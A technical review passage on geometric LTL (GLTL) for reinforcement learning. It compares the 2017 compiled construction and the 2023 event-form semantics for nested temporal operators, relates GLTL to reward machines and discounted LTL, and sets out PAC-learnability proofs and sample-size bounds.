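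The compiled machine needs three working states for this task:

- the agent has not yet reached red;
- the agent has reached red and is looking for green;
- the inner window closed before the agent found green, so it has to visit red again, although blue cells are now allowed.

The third state comes from the restart rule. If the inner window closes while the outer one stays open, the machine restarts its check of "red and eventually green" and no longer counts the earlier visit to red.

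The paper's two grids each have 25 cells, and a move goes in one of the three wrong directions with probability 0.02. The joint MDPs have 98 states. The paper doesn't explain that number, but it is plausible. Combining 25 cells with three working states and two end states would give at most 125 states, and some of these can't occur, such as acceptance in a cell that isn't green.

In the first grid, the best policy goes to red and then to green. In the second, blue cells form a partial barrier between red and green. The agent goes around the barrier to reach red, then straight through it to green.

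The agent may cross the barrier after reaching red because "until" forbids blue cells only before then. The direct route is better than a detour because the formula's time windows can expire during the extra steps. With θ = 0.01, four extra steps after red would multiply the satisfaction probability by about 0.92. Under plain LTL, a detour would be just as good if it also reached green with certainty.

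Littman and colleagues also report that the agent keeps its distance from dangerous cells whenever possible, because it might slip. How long a detour is worth taking depends on θ. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of slipping into a blue cell during one step beside it. With θ = 0.01, a detour of two extra steps before red reduces the chance of success by about 4%, so taking the risk is better. The detour is worthwhile only when θ is below about 0.0017, or a mean window of roughly 600 steps. The paper doesn't give the value of θ used for the grids.

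These results show that the compiled machine can be combined with a small environment, and that the resulting policy follows the intended order of events. They provide little evidence about learning, because the paper reports no learning curves or satisfaction probabilities for the grids and doesn't compare the policies with ones trained on hand-written rewards. The paper argues that the task is hard to state with ordinary rewards, because red and green would both need positive rewards and the agent might reasonably stop at either. This problem applies to rewards that depend only on the current cell. The joint MDP avoids it by adding memory and ending the run at acceptance or rejection.

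### Comparison with reward machines

Reward machines also add memory to an environment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", and it gives a reward of 1 on delivery. Its transitions are deterministic, whereas a specification MDP also has random transitions when windows close. After averaging over the expiries, ◇_θ goal is an ordinary reward machine with one working state and a discount of 1 − θ.

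Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up learning. If the robot walks into the office without coffee, their algorithm also computes the reward the same movement would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee, and learns from both cases. The method should also work for GLTL, because the learner knows every transition probability of the specification MDP.

Alur and colleagues compile discounted LTL into reward machines, but only for formulas whose operators all share one discount factor. With different factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, because it must balance scores that shrink at different rates. A specification MDP stays finite even if every operator has its own θ, since it records only which windows are still open and how far each check has progressed.

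In many tasks compiled this way, the agent still earns nothing until it finishes. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, describe the same problem for machines that give a reward of 1 when a formula over a finite trace becomes true. They replace true and false with degrees of satisfaction between 0 and 1, so that the agent earns rewards for partial progress. In their experiments, this worked at least as well as the true-or-false version, and better in some environments. In GLTL, averaging over the random expiries rewards the agent at every safe step for "always", but still only at the goal for "eventually" and "until".

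## What nested operators mean

Alur and colleagues dismiss GLTL in one sentence of their survey of earlier work for its "unclear semantics for nesting operators", but give no example. If they are right, the fault is serious, because the progress, response and stability patterns of LTL all place one temporal operator inside another.

In the taxi formula ◇(p ∧ ◇q), "pick up the passenger, then deliver", the task inside the outer "eventually" begins with the pick-up and ends with the delivery, perhaps much later. The definition for plain propositions doesn't settle whether the outer window must stay open until the pick-up or until the delivery.

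Littman and colleagues define nested operators through their compilation tables, and Yang and colleagues define them through the 2023 event form. Both definitions give every nested formula an exact probability on every trace, but for some formulas and traces one gives 0 and the other almost 1. Neither paper works out such cases, so the probabilities below come from applying both definitions to fixed traces.

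### The 2023 event form

For nested formulas, the event form applies its rules for single operators recursively. The translation T rewrites the part inside an operator as well as the operator itself:

- T(◇_θ ψ) = ¬e U T(ψ)
- T(□_θ ψ) = T(ψ) U (T(ψ) ∧ e)

The rule for "until" extends in the same way, and T keeps "not", "and", "or" and "next" in place. Every expiring operator gets its own expiration event e, independent of the others.

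Yang and colleagues give the example □(a ∧ ◇b). Write e₁ for the expiry of "always" and e₂ for the expiry of "eventually". The translation is

(a ∧ (¬e₂ U b)) U ((a ∧ (¬e₂ U b)) ∧ e₁)

Suppose a holds at every step and b holds only at step 2. If e₁ first comes true at step 1, the "always" window covers steps 0 and 1. From each of these steps, b has to come true before e₂ does, so the trace satisfies the formula if e₂ stays false at steps 0 and 1. If e₁ first comes true at step 3, the window also covers step 3. b never holds from that step on, so the trace fails the formula.

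All checks of ◇b in this example share one series of expiries. When e₂ comes true, it closes every open "eventually" window. A third possible reading, which is harder to satisfy, would give each starting step its own random window. If θ is 0.01 and b is nine steps away, all nine checks succeed with probability 0.99^9, or about 0.91, under the shared series, compared with 0.99^(9+8+…+1), or about 0.64, under separate windows.

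Yang and colleagues write that an expiration event makes the entire corresponding subformula expire, which suggests that any unfinished task inside it ends too. Under their rules, however, T(ψ) has to be true at the step when "always" closes, and whether it is true can depend on much later steps. When they explain "eventually", they also swap the parts of its formula and write ¬T(ψ) U e, which would require ψ to stay false until the window closes. Only the displayed rule, ¬e U T(ψ), agrees with their proof.

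An earlier paper by Yang and colleagues, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explains GLTL using a formula with only one operator, ◇_0.1 goal, which raises none of these questions.

### Tasks still unfinished when the outer window closes

In the 2017 construction, if the outer window closes while an inner check is still running, "eventually" rejects and "always" accepts. This fits the informal explanation by Littman and colleagues that "eventually" requires the inner task to succeed during the observation period, while "always" requires only that no failure is seen in that time.

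In the event form, the outer window determines only the steps from which an inner task may or must start. When the outer window ends, it does not cancel a task that has already started.

This makes a moderate difference for the taxi. Suppose it picks up its only passenger at step 10 and delivers at step 30, with θ = 0.01 for both operators. In the event form, the outer window must stay open for the 10 steps before the pick-up, and the inner window for the 20 steps between pick-up and delivery, so the satisfaction probability is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. In the construction, the inner window must still stay open for those 20 steps, but the outer window must stay open for all 30, so the probability is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Both readings favour a quick pick-up and a quick delivery, but the construction penalizes a slow delivery more.

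The difference is far larger for "always eventually b", the formula for a robot that must keep returning to a site b. In the example below, the robot never visits b, the outer "always" has expiration probability θ₁, and the inner "eventually" has expiration probability θ₂.

It scores 0 in the event form because the formula requires a visit from step 0 onwards, whatever happens to the outer window later, and no visit occurs.

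In the construction, the inner machine keeps looking for b. At each step its window closes with probability θ₂, and the whole formula fails. Otherwise the outer window closes with probability θ₁, and the machine accepts, although b is still missing. If neither window closes, the next step is the same as this one. The probability of acceptance V therefore satisfies

V = (1 − θ₂) × (θ₁ + (1 − θ₁)V)

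and solving for V gives

V = θ₁(1 − θ₂) / (θ₂ + θ₁(1 − θ₂))

This is the probability that the outer window closes before the inner one, with ties counting as failures. It is about 0.50 when θ₁ and θ₂ are both 0.01. Allowing more time for each visit makes the problem worse. With θ₁ = 0.01 and θ₂ = 0.001, the robot that never visits b scores 0.91.

With one site, visiting still scores slightly higher than not visiting under this construction. A robot that reaches b at steps 9, 19, 29 and so on scores 0.52 when both probabilities are 0.01.

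With two sites, the ranking reverses. Suppose a robot can either wait or drive around a one-way loop of ten cells, where a is the starting cell and b is the last cell before it. The task is to keep visiting both:

□◇a ∧ □◇b

A robot that stays at a forever satisfies □◇a with probability 1 and □◇b with probability 0.50, and the construction multiplies these to give a score of 0.50. A robot that keeps driving visits each site every tenth step. Its probabilities are 0.53 for a and 0.52 for b, so its score is about 0.27. The robot therefore scores higher by staying at a than by visiting both sites, even though the task requires both.

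Shorter gaps between visits don't solve this. Even if the robot could switch between a and b at every step, it would score only 0.44, less than it gets by staying put.

| Behaviour | 2017 construction | 2023 event form |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at a | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drives around the loop | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Switches sites at every step | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The event form ranks the three behaviours sensibly. The two readings agree on the last row because a visit is never more than one step away, so the robot never avoids a wait because an outer window closes.

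These scores are for behaviour fixed in advance, but an agent trained on the joint MDP of the 2017 construction can see when a window closes. It can stay at a until the window of □◇a closes, then drive to b and stay there, which succeeds with probability 0.64. That policy is better than always staying at a, but the agent still doesn't patrol.

Other discounted logics have had a similar split. *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005) gives two definitions of a discounted version of computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that can also describe branching futures. One evaluates formulas along paths, and the other updates their values repeatedly until they stop changing. The two definitions agree for the ordinary logic but differ for the discounted one, so the designer of a logic with time limits has to choose which kind of definition to use.

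### Longer outer windows reverse two LTL formulas

Lengthening GLTL's windows brings a formula with a single operator closer to its LTL meaning. As θ goes to 0, the probability that a trace satisfies ◇_θ goal goes to 1 if the trace reaches the goal and stays at 0 if it doesn't.

For nested operators, the result depends on which windows grow. For example, the outer window can grow without limit while the inner windows keep a mean of 100 steps. A designer might well choose this so that the outer window covers the whole mission and the inner windows limit the wait for each visit.

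Take "always eventually p" first. With an endless outer window, the machine never gets to stop checking. At every step without p, the inner "eventually" window closes with probability θ₂, and a single closing at such a step makes the formula fail. At a step with p, nothing can go wrong. The satisfaction probability is therefore

(1 − θ₂)^(number of steps without p)

where the count runs over the whole infinite trace. If p fails infinitely often, the probability is 0, no matter how short the gaps are.

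For "eventually always p", the inner operator is an "always", which succeeds when its window closes with p still true. At every step with p, its window closes with probability θ₂, and one such closing is enough to satisfy the whole formula. The satisfaction probability is

1 − (1 − θ₂)^(number of steps with p)

If p holds infinitely often, this is 1, however briefly p holds each time.

The construction and the event form share both limits because they differ only in what happens when the outer window closes, and in the limit it never closes.

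When the outer windows never end, GLTL therefore swaps the LTL meanings of the two formulas. "Eventually always p" is certain to hold whenever p holds infinitely often, and "always eventually p" can hold only if p fails finitely often.

The table gives event-form scores for two pendulums, with a mean inner window of 100 steps. One spins forever and is upright at steps 9, 19, 29 and so on. The other swings up by step 50 and stays balanced.

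| Formula and behaviour | Mean outer window 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □◇upright, spinning | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| □◇upright, balanced | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ◇□upright, spinning | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| ◇□upright, balanced | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |

With a mean outer window of 100, ◇□upright still separates the balanced pendulum from the spinning one by a wide margin. The margin is small at 10,000 and disappears in the limit, because the spinning pendulum gets a new attempt at "always upright" each time it passes the top. An attempt succeeds if the inner window closes during that one step, which has a 1% chance of happening, so with enough attempts one of them succeeds.

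The spinning pendulum has the opposite problem with □◇upright, which it satisfies in LTL. Each turn includes nine steps away from the top, and the chance of no expiry during those steps is 0.91, so over hundreds of turns at least one failure is almost certain.

The construction gives somewhat different numbers when the outer window is short. With a mean outer window of 100, for example, the balanced pendulum scores only 0.30 for ◇□upright, because the outer window often closes while the machine is still checking that the pendulum stays up. The difference disappears as the outer window grows.

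### Lengthening the inner windows first

The other order gives a better result, at least in the event form. If θ₂ goes to 0 before θ₁, the inner windows become endless while the outer window is still finite.

For "always eventually p" in the event form, a wait for p can then be any length, provided that p arrives. The formula therefore holds exactly when some visit to p comes at or after the step when the outer window closes. If p holds infinitely often, there is always such a visit. If the last visit is at step m, the outer window has to close by step m, which has probability 1 − (1 − θ₁)^(m+1). This probability goes to 0 as θ₁ also goes to 0. The limit is therefore 1 if p holds infinitely often and 0 otherwise, as in LTL.

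The result for "eventually always p" follows by negation, since ◇□p means the same as ¬□◇¬p in both versions of GLTL. The limit for ◇□p is 1 if p fails only finitely often and 0 otherwise, again as in LTL.

The construction goes wrong when the inner window never closes. An "eventually p" inside an "always" can then never fail, so the outer window sooner or later closes, the machine accepts, and "always eventually p" is true of every run. "Eventually always p" is false of every run, because the inner "always" can never finish successfully before the outer window closes.

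The effect is already strong with a mean outer window of 100 steps and a mean inner window of 10,000:

| Formula and behaviour | 2017 construction | 2023 event form |
|---|---|---|
| □◇p, p never holds | 0.990 | 0 |
| □◇p, p holds at steps 9, 19, 29, … | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| ◇□p, p always holds | 0.010 | 1 |
| ◇□p, p holds at steps 9, 19, 29, … | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Under the construction, a pendulum that stays upright forever from the first step has a 1% chance of satisfying "eventually always upright".

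If both windows grow at the same rate, neither version converges to LTL. With θ₁ = θ₂, the construction's score for a run that never visits p tends to one half. The score for a run that visits p every tenth step tends to 10/19, or about 0.53, in both versions, although the run fully satisfies the formula under LTL. That limit depends on the ratio of the two expiration probabilities, which stays the same when both shrink at the same rate.

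The order of limits is a familiar issue in games with several discount factors. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) uses nested limits, in which the discount rates go to 0 one after another. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) instead makes all discount factors depend on one parameter. As that parameter approaches 1, the discounted games turn into games scored by long-run averages, with weights and priorities derived from how each factor depends on the parameter. Similarly, a GLTL designer who wants very long time limits needs to specify how fast each one grows.

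A designer who wants the LTL meaning must therefore use the event form and make the inner windows much longer than the outer one. For the robot that visits b at steps 9, 19, 29 and so on, a mean outer window of 100 steps requires a mean inner window of about 1,800 steps to reach a satisfaction probability of 0.95. Designers usually want the opposite, a long mission with a short wait for each visit.

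### An obligation lost in a restart

The construction's second fault, unrelated to the lengths of the windows, is that it runs only one copy of an inner machine at a time and restarts that copy when it finishes. LTL instead evaluates the formula inside an "always" from every step, even if earlier checks are still going on.

Suppose a delivery robot has to answer every order (a) by collecting a parcel (b) and then handing one over (c):

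□(a → ◇(b ∧ ◇c))

An order arrives at step 0, and the robot collects a parcel at step 1. A second order arrives at step 2. The robot hands over its parcel at step 3 and does nothing more. The trace is {a}, {b}, {a}, {c}, {}, {}, … This trace violates the formula in LTL because the robot never collects a parcel after the second order.

If no window closes, the inner machine of the construction goes through these states:

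| Step | Label | Inner machine after reading the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {a} | Looking for b |
| 1 | {b} | Looking for c |
| 2 | {a} | Looking for c |
| 3 | {c} | Accepts, then restarts |

At step 2 the machine is halfway through checking the first order, and its moves there don't depend on a. When it restarts after step 3, the second order has already passed. The remaining labels are empty, so every later check succeeds immediately, and the machine eventually accepts.

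With θ = 0.01 for all three operators, this trace has a satisfaction probability of 0.96 under the construction but only 0.02 under the event form. The event form also checks the implication from step 2, so the trace can succeed only if the "always" window closes at step 0 or 1.

An agent trained on the construction therefore has no reason to act on orders that arrive while it is carrying a parcel. To track both orders, the machine would have to run a second copy of the check or use extra states to represent it.

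The same fault can give an "eventually" formula a low probability on a trace that satisfies it. The negation of the delivery formula is ◇(a ∧ □(b → □¬c)), which means "at some point an order arrives that the robot never fulfils". The trace satisfies this formula in LTL because of the second order, but the construction gives the formula a probability of only 0.04.

Restarting does not cause this problem in the simpler response formula □(a → ◇b). If a second a arrives during the check for b, the next b satisfies both obligations. An obligation can be lost only if the inner task has at least two stages, so that a check already under way can have fewer stages left than a new one.

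### What discounted LTL does with the same formulas

Discounted LTL scores each trace without random expiries, and its nested operators have one published meaning. Almagor and colleagues define a formula's score from the scores of its parts at every step of the trace. An inner formula has its own score from each starting step, even if earlier checks have not finished, so no obligation disappears.

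Alur and colleagues work out "eventually always p". Take an unbroken stretch of m steps with p that starts at step n. With discount factors λ₁ for "eventually" and λ₂ for "always", the stretch is worth

λ₁^n × (1 − λ₂^m)

The score of the trace is the largest value of any of its stretches. The factor λ₁ sets how much an early start matters, and λ₂ sets how much length matters. The score of "always eventually p" is 1 minus the largest value that the same expression takes on any stretch without p.

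With both factors at 0.99, the spinning pendulum scores 0.009 for ◇□upright and the balanced one scores 0.61. As λ₁ goes to 1, which makes the outer window endless, the spinning pendulum's score rises only to 0.01, while the balanced one's rises to 1. For □◇upright, the spinning pendulum scores 0.91 because its longest gap is nine steps, and a pendulum that never comes up scores 0.

The two logics diverge because GLTL adds up the chances from separate steps and discounted LTL doesn't. As the outer time limit goes to infinity, the GLTL value of "eventually always p" becomes 1 − (1 − θ₂)^total, where total is the number of steps with p. The discounted LTL value becomes 1 − λ₂^longest, where longest is the length of the longest unbroken run of p. If p means being at the top, a thousand separate moments there are worth almost as much as permanent balance in GLTL, but no more than a single moment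 in discounted LTL.

Designers don't always want to score the best or worst case either. A pendulum that falls once after 500 steps and then recovers for another 500 scores no more than one that falls after 500 steps and stays down. In other tasks, the extreme case is the right measure. Almagor and colleagues describe a disk whose bits flip at random. A repair procedure introduces more errors at first and corrects them only if it runs long enough. Their formula nests a discounted "eventually" inside another one and places both under an ordinary "always", so the score is higher when repairs are frequent and each runs for a long time. A single very short repair is enough to lower the score, because it can ruin the disk.

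The objection to GLTL is fair by this standard, because GLTL has two meanings and both can differ greatly from that of the LTL formula with the same operators. Both meanings are precise, though, so "unclear" is not quite the right word.

### Formulas on which both versions agree

The two versions of GLTL differ only when one expiring operator contains another. They give the same satisfaction probability on every fixed trace for:

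- a single "always", "eventually" or "until" over propositions, such as ◇goal or ¬spill U goal;
- a single operator over a combination of propositions, such as □(busy → ¬conference), because the machine can check the combination in one step;
- any combination of such formulas with "not", "and" and "or", such as ◇a ∧ ◇b ∧ □¬spill.

For these formulas, longer windows also lead to the LTL meaning, in whatever order the designer lengthens them.

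Three of the five standard control tasks that Littman and colleagues translate are of this kind: mountain car, cart pole and the 4 × 3 grid. The taxi task nests one "eventually" in another, and the two readings differ only in how strongly they penalize a slow delivery. The red-green grid task is similar. On the five-cell path considered earlier, the event form gives 0.94 rather than the construction's 0.92, because the time limit on the outer "eventually" only has to last until the agent reaches red.

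The remaining task is the pendulum's ◇□upright. The choice of version and of both expiration probabilities can determine whether balancing is worth much more than spinning. The formula appears in the 2017 paper only in plain LTL. The paper also includes an expiring "always" around an expiring "eventually", but only to show where the brackets go.

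## Why random time limits make tasks learnable

A learning agent can only estimate its environment's transition probabilities from experience, and the estimates are always slightly wrong. These errors do little harm with discounted rewards, but they can ruin the result with plain LTL.

### The simulation lemma

In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a result for discounted rewards known as the simulation lemma. Informally, for any MDP and any tolerance ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that if every transition probability in a model is within ε′ of the true value, the best policy for the model is within ε of optimal in the real environment. Discounting helps because errors take many steps to build up, and rewards that far ahead count for little.

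Littman and colleagues show with a small example that LTL has no such lemma. An agent starts in a good state g and has two actions. Each action either keeps it in g or moves it to a bad state, where it stays forever. The task is □g, "always stay in the good state".

Let p be the probability that an action leaves g. An agent that keeps repeating the action is still in g after n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. This goes to 0 as n grows unless p = 0, so the satisfaction probability is 1 if p = 0 and 0 otherwise.

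Suppose the first action never leaves g and the second leaves it once in a million tries. A model that swaps the two actions is wrong by only 0.000001, but its best policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 instead of 1. Making the model more accurate doesn't help, because the second action's chance of leaving g could just as well be one in a billion.

More experience can't prove that an action is perfectly safe either. If an action has p = 0.001, an agent that tries it 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never leaving g. A million tries without leaving would practically rule out p = 0.001, but not a p of one in ten million.

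### Which LTL formulas an agent can learn

In their paper on the intractability of LTL objectives, Yang and colleagues extend this example to a theorem about all LTL formulas. They use a standard criterion, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learning algorithm collects N sampled transitions and then outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's probability of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. A formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm achieves this in every environment.

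By the theorem, an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the formula is true. The corridor task ○parcel ∧ ○○○door is finitary because the labels up to step 3 determine whether it is true. ◇goal is not finitary, because a trace that hasn't reached a goal may still reach one later. □¬spill is not finitary either, because a spill can always happen later. Therefore, none of the five standard control tasks is PAC-learnable in its plain LTL form.

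The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Both start in a state g with two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a state q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. The agent cannot return to g from h or q, and the task is ◇h.

In each environment, a policy that repeats the right action reaches h with probability 1. Every policy eventually leaves g, and the action it takes when it leaves leads to h in exactly one of the two environments. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so for any ε below one half, it can be within ε of optimal in at most one of them.

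Now suppose the agent never sees an exit from g among its N samples, which happens with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The samples then contain no clue about which environment it is in. In at least one of the two, the algorithm outputs a bad policy at least half the time, so its total chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping this at or below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this means at least 22 samples when p is 0.1, about 2,300 when p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million when p is 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every environment. The theorem also covers policies with unlimited memory and algorithms that can sample any state and action without first having to reach that state.

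Yang and colleagues extend the proof to other formulas by relabeling the states. With □¬spill, for example, they can label only q with *spill*. Avoiding a spill then means the same as reaching h, so the same bound applies.

This works for every non-finitary formula, because each has a trace that ends in a repeating pattern and whose result can still change after any number of repetitions. For □¬spill, that trace is an endless series of empty labels, which satisfies the formula, but a spill could interrupt it at any step. If the pattern is longer than one label, a chain of states replaces g, h or q. At about the same time, Alur and others proved that at least one "always" type of formula is unlearnable. The theorem by Yang and colleagues is stronger because it applies to each non-finitary formula separately.

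For finitary formulas, an automaton for the formula can be combined with the environment, much as in the joint MDP. A known PAC algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps can then learn the policy. The number of states in the automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Sample sizes in experiments

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is small. They tried all fifteen combinations of five published ways of turning LTL formulas into rewards and three learning algorithms (Q-learning and two of its relatives). In an environment like the one in the proof, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and N from 10 to 100,000. They repeated each training run many times to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum.

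For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to reach a success rate of 0.9. The paper plots these results in detail for a reward scheme that Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic published in 2020, and it reports similar results for the other schemes.

The paper's lower bound on sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. For a success rate of 0.9, it requires at least 16 samples at p = 0.1 and about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The paper calls this growth exponential, probably because p shrinks by a constant factor from one experimental setting to the next.

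A second test used the task ◇goal on a grid where moves failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and some cells trapped the agent permanently. Sample sizes went up to 150,000, and the results were similar. The experiments show that the problem appears at fairly ordinary probabilities, not just at one in a million. Because they covered only fifteen algorithms, the theorem is still needed to show that no algorithm would do better.

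### The two actions with an expiring "always"

If the task is □_θ g instead of □g, the agent only has to stay in the good state until the window closes. For the probability of success V while the agent is in g, the earlier equation for an expiring "always" becomes

V = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives

V = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)p).

With θ = 0.1, an action that leaves g with probability 0.01 has a satisfaction probability of 0.917. For an action that leaves g once in a million tries, it is 0.99999, and for one that never leaves, it is 1. An agent that mistakes the second action for the third therefore lowers its satisfaction probability by less than 0.00001, whereas under plain LTL the same mistake lowers it from 1 to 0.

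The satisfaction probability changes fastest at p = 0, where its slope has magnitude (1 − θ)/θ, or 9 for θ = 0.1. At that θ, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of p therefore changes the satisfaction probability by at most 0.009.

In the notation used here, Littman and colleagues' formula is θ/(θ + p), which omits the factor 1 − θ and gives 0.909 instead of 0.917. They also use the same symbol for the probability of staying in g and, later, for the probability of leaving it. They give 1/θ² as an upper limit on the sensitivity, or 100 for θ = 0.1. This limit is correct but much looser than necessary, apparently because an expression in the paper, 1/(0.1 + ε), leaves out the θ in the numerator. None of this affects the conclusion that small errors in the model have small effects.

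The expiring "eventually" removes the difficulty in the impossibility proof in the same way. With θ = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, the right action satisfies ◇_θ h with probability only about 0.0001, because the window almost always closes before the agent reaches h. The wrong action satisfies it with probability 0. The agent still can't identify its environment any more easily, but a wrong guess now lowers its probability of success by only about 0.0001.

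### The proof for every GLTL formula

In 2022 it was still unknown whether GLTL is PAC-learnable in general. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that it is, using the event form, in which each expiring operator has its own random expiration event. Their definition of PAC-learnable is looser than the earlier paper's, because N must still have an upper bound that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but that bound no longer has to be a polynomial. Plain LTL isn't PAC-learnable even under this definition, because the lower bound grows without limit as p shrinks.

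The proof uses a general theorem that an objective that gives each infinite run a score is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for every tolerance ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards have this property, but ◇goal in plain LTL doesn't, because two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still score 0 and 1 if only one of them reaches the goal later.

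To prove the theorem, Yang and colleagues construct a learning algorithm:

1. Choose a horizon H after which the rest of a run can change its score only slightly.
2. Replace the score of each run with the score of its first H steps followed by an arbitrary fixed ending.
3. Treat the whole history of states and actions as the agent's current state, and pay the score as a single reward at step H.
4. Apply a known PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length.

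The proof divides the tolerance ε into two halves, one for the changed scores and one for the learning algorithm. In general it needs three parts, because changing the scores can make the learned policy look better than it is and also make the best policy look worse than it is. Using ε/3 instead of ε/2 repairs the proof, and the theorem remains true.

It remains to show that GLTL objectives are uniformly continuous. Suppose that at some step the expiration events of all operators happen to come true together. Every open window then closes at that step, so later labels can't affect whether the formula is true. Yang and colleagues prove this by working outwards from the innermost part of the formula. If the formula has k operators with expiration probabilities θ₁ to θₖ, a simultaneous expiry has probability θ₁ × … × θₖ at each step. The probability of none in H steps is

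(1 − θ₁ × … × θₖ)^H.

If two traces agree for H steps, their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most this amount, which goes to 0 as H grows. The objective is therefore uniformly continuous.

The proof has a small gap because its induction has no case for "next", which this version of GLTL includes. In ◇_θ ○a, the label one step after the expiry can still matter. The gap is easy to close, since each "next" delays the decision by only one step.

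An algorithm must also be able to calculate the scores. The paper therefore proves in a second theorem that an objective is PAC-learnable with a finite amount of computation if a program can approximate the objective's score to any required accuracy. For GLTL, the program lists every possible combination of expiries in the first H steps. It uses a standard method to check the formula for each combination that includes a simultaneous expiry, then adds up the probabilities of those that make the formula true.

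This procedure is finite but impractical. With 25 cells, 4 actions and a horizon of 300 steps, there are about 10^600 possible histories. Even for a single operator, there are about 10^90 combinations of expiries. The proof shows that a limit on the number of samples exists but doesn't give a usable one.

The joint MDP of the 2017 construction is far smaller, with 98 states for each red-green grid, and its runs end on their own. If the formula has one outermost operator with θ = 0.01, at least 95% of runs end within 299 steps. If the designer cuts off the few runs that last longer, ordinary PAC algorithms for tasks of fixed length can therefore learn near-optimal policies for the joint MDP. Neither paper makes this argument, and it applies to the 2017 meaning of a formula, not to the event form.

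### How far ahead the agent has to look

From the probability of no simultaneous expiry, Yang and colleagues obtain the horizon

H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁ × … × θₖ).

For ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.01, the number of steps is about 300 for one operator, 30,000 for two nested operators, and 3 million for three. Each additional level of nesting therefore appears to multiply the number of steps by about 100.

The actual requirement is much lower, because the windows don't have to close at the same step. In the nested formula □(a → ◇b), for example, no new check of ◇b matters once the outer window has closed, and any checks still open end by the inner operator's next expiry. The agent therefore has to wait for at most two expiries, one after the other. With θ = 0.01 for both operators, the two waits together take more than about 470 steps only 5% of the time.

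The table gives the horizons for ε = 0.05. The third column is a new calculation from the event form. The last column uses the horizon that Alur and colleagues derive for discounted LTL, log ε / log λ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula.

| Operators, nested in one another | GLTL, published horizon | GLTL, windows closing in turn | Discounted LTL, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
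| 2 | 30,000 | 470 | 300 |
| 3 | 3,000,000 | 630 | 300 |

Nesting doesn't lengthen the horizon for discounted LTL, since everything that happens after step n can change the score by at most λ^n. In GLTL, each additional level of nesting adds another wait, which lengthens the horizon moderately. If two operators are side by side, as in ◇a ∧ ◇b, both windows run at the same time and about 370 steps are enough.

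### Longer windows need more data

A smaller θ brings a formula with a single operator closer to its plain LTL meaning, but the agent needs more data. Both effects can be calculated in the two-action example.

Suppose one of two actions never leaves the good state g, and the agent must have a 95% chance of finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum. It can try both actions equally often and then choose one that never left g. It needs enough tries to detect any action that would lower the score by more than 0.05. In LTL, an action that leaves g with probability 0.001 scores 0, so the lower its GLTL score, the closer the GLTL formula is to LTL.

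| θ | Mean window | GLTL score of an action with p = 0.001 | Tries needed per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.991 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.910 | 5,600 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 57,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.091 | 570,000 |
| 0 (plain LTL) | Endless | 0 | No finite number |

Windows ten times as long require about ten times as many tries here. The increase may be steeper in larger environments. For tasks of fixed length, Yang and colleagues use a PAC algorithm whose upper bound on the number of samples has one term that grows with H³ and another that grows with H⁴, where H is the horizon. A horizon ten times as long multiplies these terms by 1,000 and 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, so actual learning may need far fewer samples.

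The choice of θ therefore also determines which risks the agent can ignore. With a mean window of 100 steps, an action that fails once in 1,000 tries is only slightly worse than a safe one. If that failure is a robot falling down the stairs, the designer may want a much longer window, which requires more training. Even then, a formula with nested operators may not have its LTL meaning.

### Learning LTL without a time limit

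Some researchers have kept the ordinary meaning of LTL and obtained a guarantee by assuming something about the environment. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, then after about 3,000 tries of an action without leaving g, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never leaves g. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that relies on such a minimum. Another 2014 algorithm, by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu, who later helped to develop GLTL, requires knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. Both guarantees depend on assumptions that the agent can't verify from a finite number of samples.

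An algorithm can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a particular accuracy in advance. A 2019 method for "eventually" tasks runs for a given time, then returns a policy and an ε. This ε may be 1, in which case it guarantees nothing about the policy.

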